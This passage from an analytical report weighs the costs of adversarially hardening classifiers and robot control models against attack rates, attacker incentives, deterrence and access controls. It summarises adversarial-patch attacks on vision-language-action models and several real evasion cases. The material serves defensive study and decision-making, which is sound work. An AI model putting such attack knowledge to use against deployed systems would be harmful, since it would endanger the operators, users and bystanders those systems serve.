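The 2022 study by Lechner and colleagues that supplied the gesture table also tested driving. Each network uses a camera image to predict how the road ahead curves, and was trained on recordings of a human driver. The researchers trained several networks at budgets from 0 to 8 brightness steps and ran 400 simulated drives for each pairing of network and budget. Half the drives took place in summer and winter, the conditions in the training data, and half in autumn or at night, which were not in that data. A drive counted as a crash if the car left the road.

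Most of the ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 familiar drives without a crash. No network drove safely at the larger budgets, although a bigger network and a vision transformer did better than the rest. Adversarial training also made the unfamiliar drives worse, especially in autumn. Ordinary training gave the best driving across the four conditions combined.

None of these drives included an attacker, so the experiment measures what robust training costs and leaves out what it gains. It still implies a minimum for p*. Suppose the ordinary car never crashes unless attacked, and the hardened car crashes on a share c of unattacked drives. The most that hardening could achieve is to prevent every crash an attacker would add. Then Δe = c and Δa = 1 − c, and

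p* = c / (c + k·(1 − c))

For a single car, 1 is a reasonable value for k, because leaving the road does about as much damage whatever the cause. With that value, p* equals c, so a hardened car that crashes on 5% of ordinary drives is worth having only if attackers interfere with more than 5% of drives, which is hard to imagine. Of the 2022 experiments, this one most strongly supports the case against adversarial training.

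The gain can also be measured. *AD²* (2026) ran complete driving systems in simulated traffic, first without an attack and then with attacks on the camera at different intervals, and scored traffic violations and the share of the route completed. Running the same tests on an ordinary and a hardened version of one system would measure both halves of the cost rule.

In the 2022 lidar experiment, Lechner and colleagues repeated the follow network's certified training using networks of up to 5.7 million parameters, 16 times the original size. With the original settings, accuracy fell by 6 to 8 points at safety levels 1 and 2 and by about 31 at level 3. Changing the activation function or the weight decay mostly made accuracy fall further, and they put the typical drop at around 10 points. No certified network averaged more than 78.7% accuracy, below the 80% they consider necessary for acceptable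 behaviour on the real robot.

That threshold is uncertain because it comes from the 2021 robot tests, where a follow network with 84.7% accuracy completed every scenario and one with 76.8% completed five. The accuracy needed could be anywhere between those figures, and it probably depends on where the errors occur. The accuracy of the best level 1 network also had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across training runs, so some runs may well have passed 80%. Nobody tested these larger networks on the robot.

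### For which attack rates the 2022 conclusion holds

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy outweighs the improved robustness "by an order of magnitude", but they give no attack rate or cost ratio. In percentage points, the gain in robustness is often larger than the loss of accuracy. On the gesture task, ResNet-50 trained at a budget of 2 lost 17.5 points of accuracy and gained 53.0 points of robust accuracy. ViT-Large with weight perturbation did better than the ordinary version on both measures. In some passages, the order of magnitude refers to a narrower claim, that newer training methods recover only a small part of the lost accuracy. The driving and lidar results support that claim.

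For the broader claim to hold, with a loss ten times the gain, p and k have to satisfy

k·p / (1 − p) ≤ Δe / (10·Δa)

For that ResNet-50, the right-hand side is 0.033. The claim holds for p below 3.2% when k is 1, and for p below 0.033% when k is 100.

### Robot models since 2025

Newer work tests vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. Researchers usually test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) placed a patterned square over 5% of the camera image given to a model called OpenVLA. The model failed 25.3% of tasks without the square and all of them with it.

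As a defence, they retrained the part of the model that processes images, so that its output with a patch stayed close to the original output without one. Failures under attack fell to 65.8%, while failures without an attack rose by only 1.5 points, to 26.8%. The results varied widely between groups of tasks. Without an attack, failures rose from 12.0% to 17.3% on tasks with varied objects and fell from 26.9% to 22.8% on tasks with varied goals. On the longest tasks, the retrained model still failed 91.2% of the time under attack.

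In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same defence to OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA with two cameras. Without an attack, the defence lowered success by 0.8 points on the goal tasks and 0.6 points on the long tasks. Against patches designed for the hardened model, it raised success by 63.2 and 33.8 points, respectively. Testing only with patches designed for the original model would have overestimated the gain on the long tasks as 75.2 points, more than twice the actual gain.

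Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, is less optimistic, citing earlier work in which this kind of retraining typically reduces clean accuracy by 5–15% and restores 10–50% of the robustness lost to attack. In Tai's example, an attack lowers the model's success rate from 95% to 5%, so retraining would restore 9 to 45 points. The table gives the attack rate above which hardening is worthwhile. The lidar rows assume that attacks always fool the ordinary network and add no errors to the certified one.

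| Hardened system | Unattacked success lost | Attacked success gained | p*, k = 1 | p*, k = 10 | p*, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar follower, level 1 (Lechner and colleagues) | 6.5 points | 78.7 points | 7.6% | 0.82% | 0.083% |
| Lidar follower, level 3 (same study) | 31.3 | 53.9 | 37% | 5.5% | 0.58% |
| OpenVLA, all tasks (Xu and colleagues) | 1.5 | 34.2 | 4.1% | 0.43% | 0.043% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, goal tasks (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) | 0.8 | 63.2 | 1.3% | 0.13% | 0.013% |
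| OpenVLA-OFT, long tasks (same study) | 0.6 | 33.8 | 1.7% | 0.18% | 0.018% |
| Tai's range, favourable end | 5 | 45 | 10% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| Tai's range, unfavourable end | 15 | 9 | 63% | 14% | 1.6% |

The measured losses for robot arms are far below those of 2021 and 2022, so the old conclusion no longer holds for robot learning in general. It still holds for arms that attackers rarely reach, and nobody seems to have overturned the driving result.

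The favourable rows also depend on the attacker using the expected patch. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues attacked OpenVLA with a different kind of patch on the goal tasks, hardening raised the model's success rate from 0% to only 2.8%, and it lowered unattacked success by 2.0 points. The break-even rate p* is then 42% with k at 1. Another training method protected against both kinds of patch and lowered unattacked success by only 0.2 points. On a real arm, hardening raised success under printed patches from 20.3% to 48.5%, but the paper doesn't report the hardened arm's success without a patch, so the break-even rate is unknown.

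Tai also proves a limit on having both qualities. In the notation of information theory,

I(A\*; A) + [I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ)] ≤ H(A\*) + I(X; X̃)

Here A\* is an expert's action, A is the robot's action on image X, and Ã is its action on the attacked image X̃, which differs from X by δ. I measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another, and H measures how varied the expert's actions are. The left-hand side adds capability to robustness, and the right-hand side depends only on the task and the attack. For OpenVLA, the right-hand side is about 5,000 units, while capability is about 7.5. Even in a tighter version of the bound, capability is only 5–9% of the total. The bound holds, but current robots are far from reaching it, so it can't explain the accuracy they lose.

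Hardening can also reduce errors that don't involve an attacker. With patches of random noise, the original OpenVLA failed 46.7% of tasks and the hardened one failed 27.2%. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model against worst-case disturbances and tested it under 17 kinds, most of them natural, such as dead pixels, changed lighting and reworded instructions. Success without disturbances fell from 96.0% to 95.5%, while average success with them rose from 62.6% to 76.6%. If such disturbances affect more than 3.4% of ordinary runs, the hardened model has fewer natural failures overall, and p* is zero.

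The driving experiment showed the opposite, probably because its training covered only tiny pixel changes, which are very different from the effects of autumn leaves or darkness. An organisation should therefore measure e on the inputs its system receives in use, including images taken through dirty lenses.

### Errors at the worst moment

Attackers can choose when to cause an error, and this alone can make k large. Suppose a warehouse robot's mistakes do harm only when a person is close by, which is true a share m of the time. Natural errors at random moments do harm with probability m, while an attacker who waits for a person does harm every time. Then

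k = 1/m

With a person nearby 2% of the time, k is 50, even though a collision is no worse when an attacker causes it. But natural errors may not occur at random times, and if they are five times as frequent near people, k falls to 10. The certified lidar networks made their mistakes close to obstacles, so assuming random timing would understate the harm from those mistakes.

### Cost matrices

Attackers can also choose which mistake to cause. A cost matrix records what each kind of mistake costs: the entry C(A, B) is the cost of answering A when the truth is B, and correct answers cost nothing. A cost-sensitive classifier gives the answer with the lowest expected cost, which for answer A is

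Σ over B of C(A, B) · P(B | x)

where P(B | x) is the network's probability that input x belongs to class B. With two classes, this simply moves a threshold. If missing a malignant tumour costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the classifier should answer "malignant" whenever the probability is above 1/11, or about 9%.

In *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019) assigned different costs to different mistakes by an adversarially trained ImageNet network. They picked 100 of the thousand classes at random and called them sensitive. Mistaking a sensitive object for an insensitive one had a cost of 200, the reverse had a cost of 5, and mistakes within a group had a cost of 1 or 2. They also designed an attack to raise the expected cost instead of the number of mistakes.

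| How the network chooses its answer | Accuracy, unaltered | Average cost, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Average cost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely class | 68.3% | 6.47 | 60.1% | 13.94 |
| Lowest expected cost | 61.2% | 2.38 | 49.2% | 3.50 |

Judged by error rates, choosing the most likely class is better on both kinds of input. Judged by cost, it is worse on both. An organisation that compared models only by e and a would discard the better option, which needs no retraining. The remedy is to put average costs into the rule in place of error rates:

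(1 − p)·(average cost per unaltered input) + p·(average cost per attacked input)

Error rate is also a poor measure of how much harm an attack does. An ordinary attack, aimed at random wrong answers, lowered accuracy to 57.0% and raised the average cost to 8.44. The attack aimed at raising cost caused fewer mistakes but much more harm. Average cost divided by error rate is 20.4 per natural mistake, 19.6 per mistake under the ordinary attack and 34.9 per mistake under the cost-aimed attack, so k is about 1.7 for the cost-aimed attack.

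Even this is too low for a real attacker, because the experiment attacked every image and only a tenth showed sensitive objects. Mistakes on the other images cost at most 5 each, so they contribute at most 2.0 to the average of 13.94. The sensitive images must contribute the rest, at least 119 per image. An attacker who submits only sensitive objects therefore causes mistakes that cost between 119 and 200 each, which puts k between about 6 and 10. The costs in the matrix are invented, but the same calculation works with real ones.

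The quality of cost-sensitive answers depends on how accurate the network's probabilities are. Hartnett and colleagues calibrated the attacker's copy of the network (adjusted its probabilities to match how often it is right), and the average cost under attack rose from 3.50 to 4.16. The average cost fell to 3.39 when the defender calibrated as well.

The cost matrix can also guide training. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, certify an input as robust if no allowed change can cause a high-cost misclassification. This suits a malware detector, because an attacker wants malware to look harmless but gains nothing from making harmless software look like malware. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extend the idea to any cost matrix by classifying many noisy copies of each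 input. They report better protection against high-cost mistakes without a loss of accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training gives up accuracy to prevent every mistake equally, so an organisation with a very uneven cost matrix may lose accuracy for robustness it doesn't need.

### Repeated and irreversible losses

An attacker can often reuse an attack that works. Xu and colleagues optimised each patch over many images, so a single printed patch can disrupt many tasks on any robot that runs the same model.

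Failures that happen together can be worse for the owner than independent failures with the same expected loss. Suppose a company has 1,000 robots, each with a 0.1% chance per year of a failure costing $50,000. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, whether the failures are independent or one attack disables the whole fleet. If they are independent, the chance of losing ten or more robots in a year is about one in ten million. If one attack disables them all, there is a one in a thousand chance each year of losing $50 million. Such an attack could bankrupt a company with $5 million in reserve, though the same company could ignore the risk from independent failures.

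A larger k captures part of the difference. If a thousand simultaneous failures cost $80 million because repairs fall behind and customers leave, each failure costs $80,000 instead of $50,000. But k is still used to calculate an average loss, which doesn't show whether the company would survive. The company should also decide the largest loss it can accept and check each model against that limit.

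Running different models in different robots only partly limits the damage from a single attack. Hartnett and colleagues designed an attack to raise the cost of one network's errors, then tried it on two others. It raised the average cost by about 4.4 on those two, compared with 7.5 on the original. Natural errors can also happen all at once. If robust training makes a driving network worse in autumn conditions, every car using that network will be affected in the same few weeks, so the training can itself create a correlated loss.

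Recovery matters as well. In the loan example of Raff and colleagues, suppose the bank recovers a share r_n of the loans it approved by mistake for honest applicants and a share r_a of fraudulent ones. If the loans are equally large, then

k = (1 − r_a) / (1 − r_n)

If the bank recovers 90% of its mistaken loans and none of its fraudulent ones, k is 10. Recovery alone would make k 100 only if the bank recovered 99% of its mistaken loans, which is optimistic. Raff and colleagues suggest that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude, which is more plausible when the fraudsters also ask for larger loans. Fraudsters who repeat the trick raise p rather than k, and counting the repetition in both would exaggerate the case for a robust model.

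### Who bears the costs

The people who choose the model often don't pay for its mistakes. Suppose a wrongly blocked payment costs a bank $2 in staff time and the customer $20 in trouble, while a successful fraud costs the bank $200. If the bank counts only its own costs, k is 100. Including the customer's costs lowers k to about 9. For the 2023 network, p* is 0.035% when k is 100 and 0.38% when k is about 9. If 0.1% of payments are attacks, hardening the classifier would save the bank money but raise the combined costs of the bank and its customers.

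The bias can also be toward too little robustness. When a phishing filter misses an attack, the victim loses the money and the filter's maker may lose nothing, so a maker that counts only its own losses will not make the filter robust enough. A robot's error may hurt a bystander, whether the error is natural or caused by an attack. Natural errors also affect some users more than others. When the operator of the 2021 robot wore a surgical mask, the ordinary gesture network made no mode-switching mistakes and the one trained at a budget of 2 made three.

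Zhang and Evans define their cost matrix as the potential harm to whoever deploys the model, so it omits harm to everyone else. Harm to others is harder to include, and Hartnett and colleagues warn that vague, loosely shared values are difficult to turn into numbers. An organisation can start by writing separate matrices for itself, its customers and bystanders, and calculating p* from each. If the likely attack rate is above all three values or below all three, it can choose a model without deciding whose harm matters most. Otherwise, it has to decide who should carry the risk, and the people affected have a fair claim to be consulted.

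## Attack rates that depend on the defence

The cost rule uses the same attack rate p for every model the organisation might deploy. But attackers choose whether to attack, and those who want money usually stop once attacks are no longer profitable. A more robust model can therefore reduce the number of attempted attacks as well as the number that succeed.

### When an attack stops paying

Suppose a successful attack earns 100 and each attempt costs 30. With gain g, cost c and success rate a, the attacker's expected profit per attempt is

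a·g − c

In the gesture task, attacks on the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 succeed 97.7% of the time, for a profit of 67.7 per attempt. Attacks on the ResNet-50 trained at ε = 4 succeed 23.0% of the time, for a loss of 7 per attempt. An attacker who knows these figures attacks only the first network, so hardening also prevents the 23% of attacks that would still have succeeded.

*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) gives the general condition that attacking stops being worthwhile once the defender blocks more than a fraction 1 − c/g of attacks. In this example that threshold is 70%, and the network trained at ε = 2 blocks only 55.3%, so it deters no attackers.

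Samsinger and colleagues also include a penalty f for each failed attempt, which makes the profit

a·g − (1 − a)·f − c

The attack is then profitable only if a is above (c + f)/(g + f). If a failure costs the attacker 30, for instance because the organisation closes the account, this threshold rises from 30% to 46%. The attack succeeds 44.7% of the time against the ε = 2 network, so that network is now robust enough to deter it. The ε = 2 network is also 7.4 points more accurate on unaltered images than the ε = 4 network. Punishing failed attacks can therefore reduce how robust the classifier needs to be.

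The attacker's gain may also differ from input to input. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, studied data such as payment records, where a fraudster earns more from a $2,000 transaction than from a $200 one. Their attacker goes ahead only if the gain exceeds the cost by some margin. If the margin is $10, the attacker will spend up to $190 to disguise the smaller payment and up to $1,990 to disguise the larger one, so each input has its own perturbation budget, measured in money. They found that training with one budget for all inputs can make a model less robust against attackers who target the most valuable ones. The defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs.

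### Deterrence, persistence and displacement

If hardening makes every attacker give up, the robust model's adversarial error no longer matters. Δa in the cost rule becomes a₀, the whole adversarial error of the standard model, and the break-even rate falls to

p* = Δe / (Δe + k·a₀)

Here p is the attack rate the standard model would face. The table applies this to the 2023 network on RobustBench and compares it with other ways attackers might respond.

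| Attackers' response to the robust network | Successes avoided per 100 attacks on the ordinary network | p*, k = 1 | p*, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack as often as before | 67 | 3.4% | 0.35% |
| Give up | 100 | 2.3% | 0.23% |
| Switch to another route that works half the time | 50 | 4.5% | 0.47% |
| Try again until they succeed | 0 | never worthwhile | never worthwhile |

The last row applies when robustness is slightly too low to deter attackers. Attacks on the 2023 network succeed 32.7% of the time, so with a gain of 100 and a cost of 30 they still earn an average of 2.7 per attempt. An attacker who wants one success needs about three attempts, which cost 92. The attack rate triples, so the organisation has more natural errors but just as many successful attacks. Limiting retries or making them more expensive matters a great deal in this case.

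Attack attempts can rise even as a defence improves. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a race in which a defender and an attacker search for the same software flaw. The attacker gives up once the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate reaches a certain level. According to the paper's formula, if the repair rate is fixed and the discovery rate rises, the attacker's effort grows until the product is a quarter of that level, then declines. The chance of a compromise falls throughout, and is one half when effort peaks.

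Deterrence can also make a defence look unnecessary. Suppose attackers would alter 500 of every 10,000 inputs to a service if it ran the ordinary network, but the robust network deters them all. The robust network makes about 718 mistakes on the remaining 9,500 inputs, and an audit finds no attacks. A manager who therefore sets the attack rate p to zero will prefer the ordinary network, which would make 496 mistakes on the same inputs. The attackers then return, and with k = 10 their 500 successes do as much harm as 5,000 natural errors. While the robust network is running, the organisation can't observe the attack rate that the ordinary network would face. It has to estimate that rate from its records from before it adopted the robust network, from similar organisations that run ordinary networks, or from the attackers' incentives.

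Hardening a classifier is less valuable if it displaces attackers to another method that works. Raff and colleagues point out that malware authors can get past modern antivirus programs with cheap "packing" tools, which disguise a program's contents, so they don't need to compute adversarial changes. If packing works as well as evading the classifier, hardening the classifier against computed changes doesn't reduce the harm from attacks.

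Both effects appear in *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), a model of attacks on future mobile networks. In a Stackelberg game, the defender moves first and the attacker responds. Better defence can only shrink the group of attackers who find the existing routes worthwhile, but those who remain are the most capable and have more reason to invent a new route. The amount worth spending on a new route is proportional to the square of its yield minus the square of the old yield. If a new route would yield 1 and hardening cuts the old yield from 0.9 to 0.5, that difference rises from 0.19 to 0.75, so the amount worth spending rises about fourfold.

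### Adversarial risk analysis

A defender rarely knows an attacker's gains and costs. Adversarial risk analysis treats them as uncertain quantities and derives the attack rate from them. As Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe it, the defender works through the problem from the attacker's side before choosing:

1. List the attacker's options, including doing nothing.
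2. Assign probability distributions to the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs about the defence.
3. Draw one value from each distribution and find the attacker's best option for those values. Repeat this many times. The share of draws in which an option comes out best is its estimated probability.
4. Do the same for each possible defence, then choose the defence with the highest expected utility.

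In the gesture example, suppose the gain stays at 100 but the cost of an attempt is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 50. Attacking the ordinary network is always worthwhile. Attacking the ε = 2 network is worthwhile if the cost is below 44.7 (a probability of 87%), and attacking the ε = 4 network if it is below 23 (33%). For every 100 attacks the ordinary network would face, 98 would succeed against it, compared with 39 against the ε = 2 network and 7 against the ε = 4 network. If both kinds of error do equal harm, hardening becomes worthwhile at an attack rate of 21.6% instead of 24.8%, and the ε = 2 network is no longer the best choice at any attack rate.

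The beliefs in step 2 are the hardest part. The attacker's choice depends on what they expect the defender to do, which may depend on what they think the defender expects, and so on. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely reasoned more than two levels deep, so a defender can usually stop early. The defender may also be wrong about how the attacker decides, since some attackers act out of habit instead of calculating a profit.

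In *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a small Spanish company that manages documents online. A competitor might flood the company's website with traffic, hoping to take its customers. The company could buy protection that absorbs the traffic, at prices from €2,400 for 2 gigabits per second to €12,000 for 1,000. For each level of protection, the researchers simulated the competitor's decision 1,000 times.

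With no protection, the competitor always attacked, making about 28 attempts on average. With 10 gigabits of protection it still always attacked, making about 21 attempts, a quarter fewer. The company's own assumptions implied that only about 3% of these would get through, but this didn't deter the competitor, partly because the model assumes it likes taking risks. With 1,000 gigabits it never attacked, and the best set of controls included that level of protection. Much of the model is based on expert judgement, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern that partial protection reduced the attempts and near-complete protection stopped them.

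### A spam filter that anticipates changes

The same method can operate inside a classifier. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, built a spam filter that considers what a message may have looked like before a spammer changed it. An ordinary Bayesian filter compares the probability of seeing the received message x′ among spam with its probability among legitimate mail. Their filter replaces the probability for spam with

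Σ over x of P(x → x′ | x, spam) · P(x | spam)

where x ranges over the possible originals. The first factor is the probability that a spammer would turn x into x′, and it comes from simulating the spammer's decision.

The sum can become very long. If a spammer may add or remove any of 54 words, there are 2⁵⁴ possible changes. Naveiro and colleagues mostly considered spammers who add at most one word, so a message containing ten of these words has only 11 possible originals.

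The experiment used 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 were spam, with three quarters for training and the rest for testing, over 100 random splits. The protected filter was more than 90% accurate on attacked mail, while the ordinary filter missed a large share of altered spam. The protected filter even did better than the ordinary filter did on unattacked mail, with fewer false alarms and fewer missed spam messages. If that result holds elsewhere, p* is zero, because the protected filter is better at any attack rate.

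There are good reasons to doubt that the filter would do as well against real spammers. Naveiro and colleagues attribute the drop in false alarms to how easy it is to add a word. Spammers nearly always do it, so the filter treats a message with no sign of alteration as less likely to be spam. If most real spammers don't alter their messages, the filter would presumably let their spam through for the same reason. The simulated spammers also had gains and costs equal to the averages that the filter assumed.

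A further experiment partly addresses the second doubt. The researchers changed the spammers' beliefs about the filter and compared their method with a game-theoretic filter that assumes those beliefs are known exactly. The two performed similarly when the spammers behaved as expected. When the spammers' beliefs were far from the assumed ones, the game-theoretic filter performed worse, while the researchers' method stayed above 87% accuracy. However, assuming too much uncertainty lowered accuracy against predictable spammers.

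### Randomising against unknown types of attacker

Game theorists can model unknown attackers with a Bayesian game, in which the defender doesn't know which type of attacker it faces but has a probability for each type. Both sides know these probabilities and all the possible payoffs. The solution is an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone.

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, worked out what the defender's classifier looks like in such an equilibrium. The defender chooses the largest expected gain G to allow each type, and flags each input just often enough to enforce those limits. For a single type of card fraudster, who gains the amount A if the payment goes through and nothing if the bank stops it, the probability of flagging is

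max(0, 1 − G/A)

The bank can do this by drawing a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each payment and flagging the payment if its probability reaches the threshold. In effect, it picks one classifier at random from a family. A fixed threshold would let fraudsters learn the largest amount that always gets through.

Roussillon and Loiseau illustrated this with 284,807 European card transactions, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. The bank flagged about 90% of €700 payments when a false alarm cost it 0.6% of the amount, and about 10% when a false alarm cost 7.4%. By the formula, G is roughly €70 in the first case and €630 in the second, and the bank never flags payments below G.

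The fraudsters in this model choose which payment to attempt, but the share of fraudulent payments stays fixed. The model therefore leaves out deterrence. For example, a limit of €70 would discourage anyone whose attempts cost more than that.

Randomising between networks can also deter attacks with slightly less natural error. If the robot's operator sends a random 91% of gesture images to the ε = 4 network and the rest to the ordinary one, attacks succeed less than 30% of the time, so they still aren't worthwhile. Natural error falls from 31.4% to 29.2%. This works only if attackers can't tell which network will receive an image.

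Banks and colleagues object that it is unrealistic to assume both sides know the attackers' payoffs, because attackers hide them. They also argue that equilibrium defences are often too pessimistic and expensive. The benefit of this pessimism is that Roussillon and Loiseau's classifier, which maximises the defender's worst-case result, doesn't depend on predicting what each type of attacker will do. Adversarial risk analysis seems the better choice for an organisation with real evidence about its attackers, such as a bank with years of fraud cases. A randomised equilibrium defence makes more sense when the organisation can estimate what each attack would gain but knows little about how attackers think.

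### Lowering the attack rate without changing the model

An organisation can also discourage attackers without retraining the classifier for robustness, and so without adding natural errors. Raff and colleagues recommend four kinds of control against evasion:

- Access barriers, such as requiring a credit card or a security key to sign up. Getting past the barrier should be harder or riskier than attacking the model.
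- Extra rules written by people, chosen so that evading the model doesn't also evade the rule.
- Frequent retraining, so that an attack stops working before it has repaid the effort of developing it.
- Random audits to keep track of p, together with checks for customers who behave oddly. Someone who seems to live in France but keeps requesting translations between other languages may be trying to copy the model.

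The effect of retraining depends on how long an attack stays useful. If an attack on the ordinary gesture network costs 5,000 to develop and then earns 67.7 a day from one attempt, the attacker recovers the development cost after 74 days. Monthly retraining would make the attack unprofitable, but quarterly retraining would be too slow to deter it. This assumes that the attack fails on the new model, which is doubtful if the organisation retrains the same network on nearly the same data. Retraining still helps if it only makes the attack less effective. At a success rate of 33%, which Raff and colleagues cite for attackers with partial knowledge, the profit falls to 3 per attempt.

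They then reviewed eight published cases. Three weren't evasion attacks: researchers copied a translation model, a face-recognition company exposed its code and training data, and Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its search results. Raff and colleagues made these suggestions for the other five:

| Evasion case | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|
| Harmless-looking text added to malware deceived the Cylance detector | Robust learning, one of the only viable options |
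| Criminals used deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face check and stole $77 million | Fingerprints, or in-person registration with a cryptographic key |
| Researchers built a copy of Proofpoint's spam filter and used it to evade the original | Nothing in particular, because other parts of the detection system still worked |
| A printed patch on a hat hid the wearer from face recognition | Varying the threshold, or cropping out the patch |
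| A sound played during speech deceived a voice-recognition login | Accepting calls only from registered phones |

Cylance is the exception. Its customers run the detector on their own computers, so the company can't put a barrier in front of it or limit attempts. The tax office had better options because it controlled who could submit an invoice.

The remedies are plausible, but nobody measured how much any of them would lower p. Some would also inconvenience many honest people. In-person registration might have stopped the tax fraud, but every business that files invoices would have to make the trip. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that controls can inconvenience users and create work for staff, but their cost model has no term for either.

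### Comparing an access barrier with a robust model

The friction can go on the same scale as the errors. Let φ be the average cost of a control per honest input, in units of one natural error. It includes users' time, staff time and the value of customers who leave. If the control keeps out a share s of attackers, the expected cost with the standard model, for every input that would have arrived without the control, is

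(1 − p)·(e + φ) + (1 − s)·p·k·a

In one example, attackers alter 100 of every 10,000 inputs to a service, and k is 10. The service can replace RobustBench's ordinary network with the 2023 one, require a verified payment card at sign-up, or do both. The table assumes that the card check keeps out 90% of attackers and that the rest attack as often as before, whichever network the service runs.

| Choice | Natural errors | Cost of successful attacks | Total with φ = 0.02 | Total with φ = 0.06 |
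|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no card check | 517 | 1,000 | 1,517 | 1,517 |
| Robust network, no card check | 748 | 327 | 1,075 | 1,075 |
| Ordinary network with card check | 517 | 100 | 815 | 1,211 |
| Robust network with card check | 748 | 33 | 979 | 1,375 |

The card check is cheaper than the robust network as long as φ is below 0.046. If a natural error costs $2, that is about nine cents per honest input, which is generous for a user who signs up once and then submits thousands of inputs, but small for someone who uses the service once. If the check drives away 3% of honest inputs and each is worth two natural errors, that loss alone brings φ to 0.06, and the robust network is the better choice.

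Using both the card check and the robust network is never the cheapest option here. Once the card check has removed 90% of the attackers, only about 0.1% of the remaining inputs are attacks, which is below the robust network's break-even rate of 0.35%. An organisation should therefore decide on its access controls first, then use the resulting lower attack rate to decide how robust to make the classifier.

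The 90% figure is an assumption and may be too high, since criminals can buy stolen cards. With φ at 0.02, the card check is still cheaper than the robust network if it keeps out at least 64% of attackers.

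## Choosing when the attack rate is uncertain

An organisation that estimates p from audits and feasibility ratings often gets a range that includes the break-even rate. Suppose the operator of the gesture-controlled robot believes that attackers alter between 0.1% and 10% of images, and that k is 10. For ResNet-50, ordinary training and training at ε = 4 break even at 3.2%, so the operator can't tell from the range alone which network to use.

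### Three rules and three different choices

The table gives the expected harm per image, counting a natural error as 1, calculated from the gesture results of Lechner and colleagues. It leaves out the networks trained at ε = 1 and ε = 8, which never have the lowest expected harm.

| Training budget ε | Cost if p = 0.1% | Cost if p = 1% | Cost if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.075 | 0.162 | 1.036 |
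| 2 | 0.244 | 0.282 | 0.663 |
| 4 | 0.316 | 0.334 | 0.513 |

An operator who minimises expected cost under a best guess of 1% keeps the ordinary network.

A more cautious operator might choose the network with the smallest worst-case cost. This rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who proved in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) that a solution exists under quite weak conditions. All three networks cost more as p rises, so the worst case is always 10%, the top of the range. The operator therefore chooses as if 10% were the true rate and picks ε = 4.

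Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first appeared in 1954, recalls that Wald never argued for the rule and said only that it might appeal to some people. Savage preferred to minimise the largest regret, which is the cost of the chosen option minus the cost of the best option for the true p. These are the regrets for the robot, calculated before rounding:

| Training budget ε | Regret if p = 0.1% | Regret if p = 10% | Largest regret |
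|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.523 | 0.523 |
| 2 | 0.170 | 0.150 | 0.170 |
| 4 | 0.241 | 0 | 0.241 |

The ε = 2 network has the smallest maximum regret. It has the lowest cost only when p is between 3.2% and 3.3%, but its cost is never very far above the lowest. Checking the two ends of the range is enough to find the maximum regret. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) explains that a fixed classifier's cost is a straight line in the unknown frequency, while the best achievable cost is a concave curve, so the gap between them is widest at one end.

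### What the operator has to know

The best guess for p has to be the mean of the operator's beliefs, which can be well above the value that seems most typical. An operator who says p is "somewhere between 0.1% and 10%" could mean that every factor of ten in that range is equally likely, or that every percentage point is. In the first case, p is as likely to be below 1% as above it, but its mean is 2.1% and the ordinary network is still the best choice. In the second case, the mean is 5.05% and the operator should use ε = 4.

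The worst-case rule needs only an upper limit, but its choice depends heavily on that limit. The rule can also lead to inaction. Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007), in *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions*, give the example of a company planning a direct-marketing campaign without knowing what proportion of people would buy. If it minimises its largest possible loss, it may plan as though nobody would buy. They recommend minimising the largest regret instead, and show that this regret can be made smaller if the company can narrow the range of possible proportions.

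Decision theorists have also studied cases between a single best guess and the whole range. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People tend to prefer betting on the urn with known proportions, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the other urn can explain this, because red and black would both need a probability below one half.

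Gilboa and Schmeidler suppose that such a person considers a set of probability distributions and judges each option by its lowest expected value across the set. They prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms behaves this way. The most distinctive axiom is that someone indifferent between two options never ranks a mixture of them lower than either. For the robot, the choice depends on how wide the set is. If it includes a rate of 10%, the operator chooses ε = 4. If it comes from several experts whose mean rates run from 0.5% to 2%, the worst case is 2%, and the ordinary network is the best choice.

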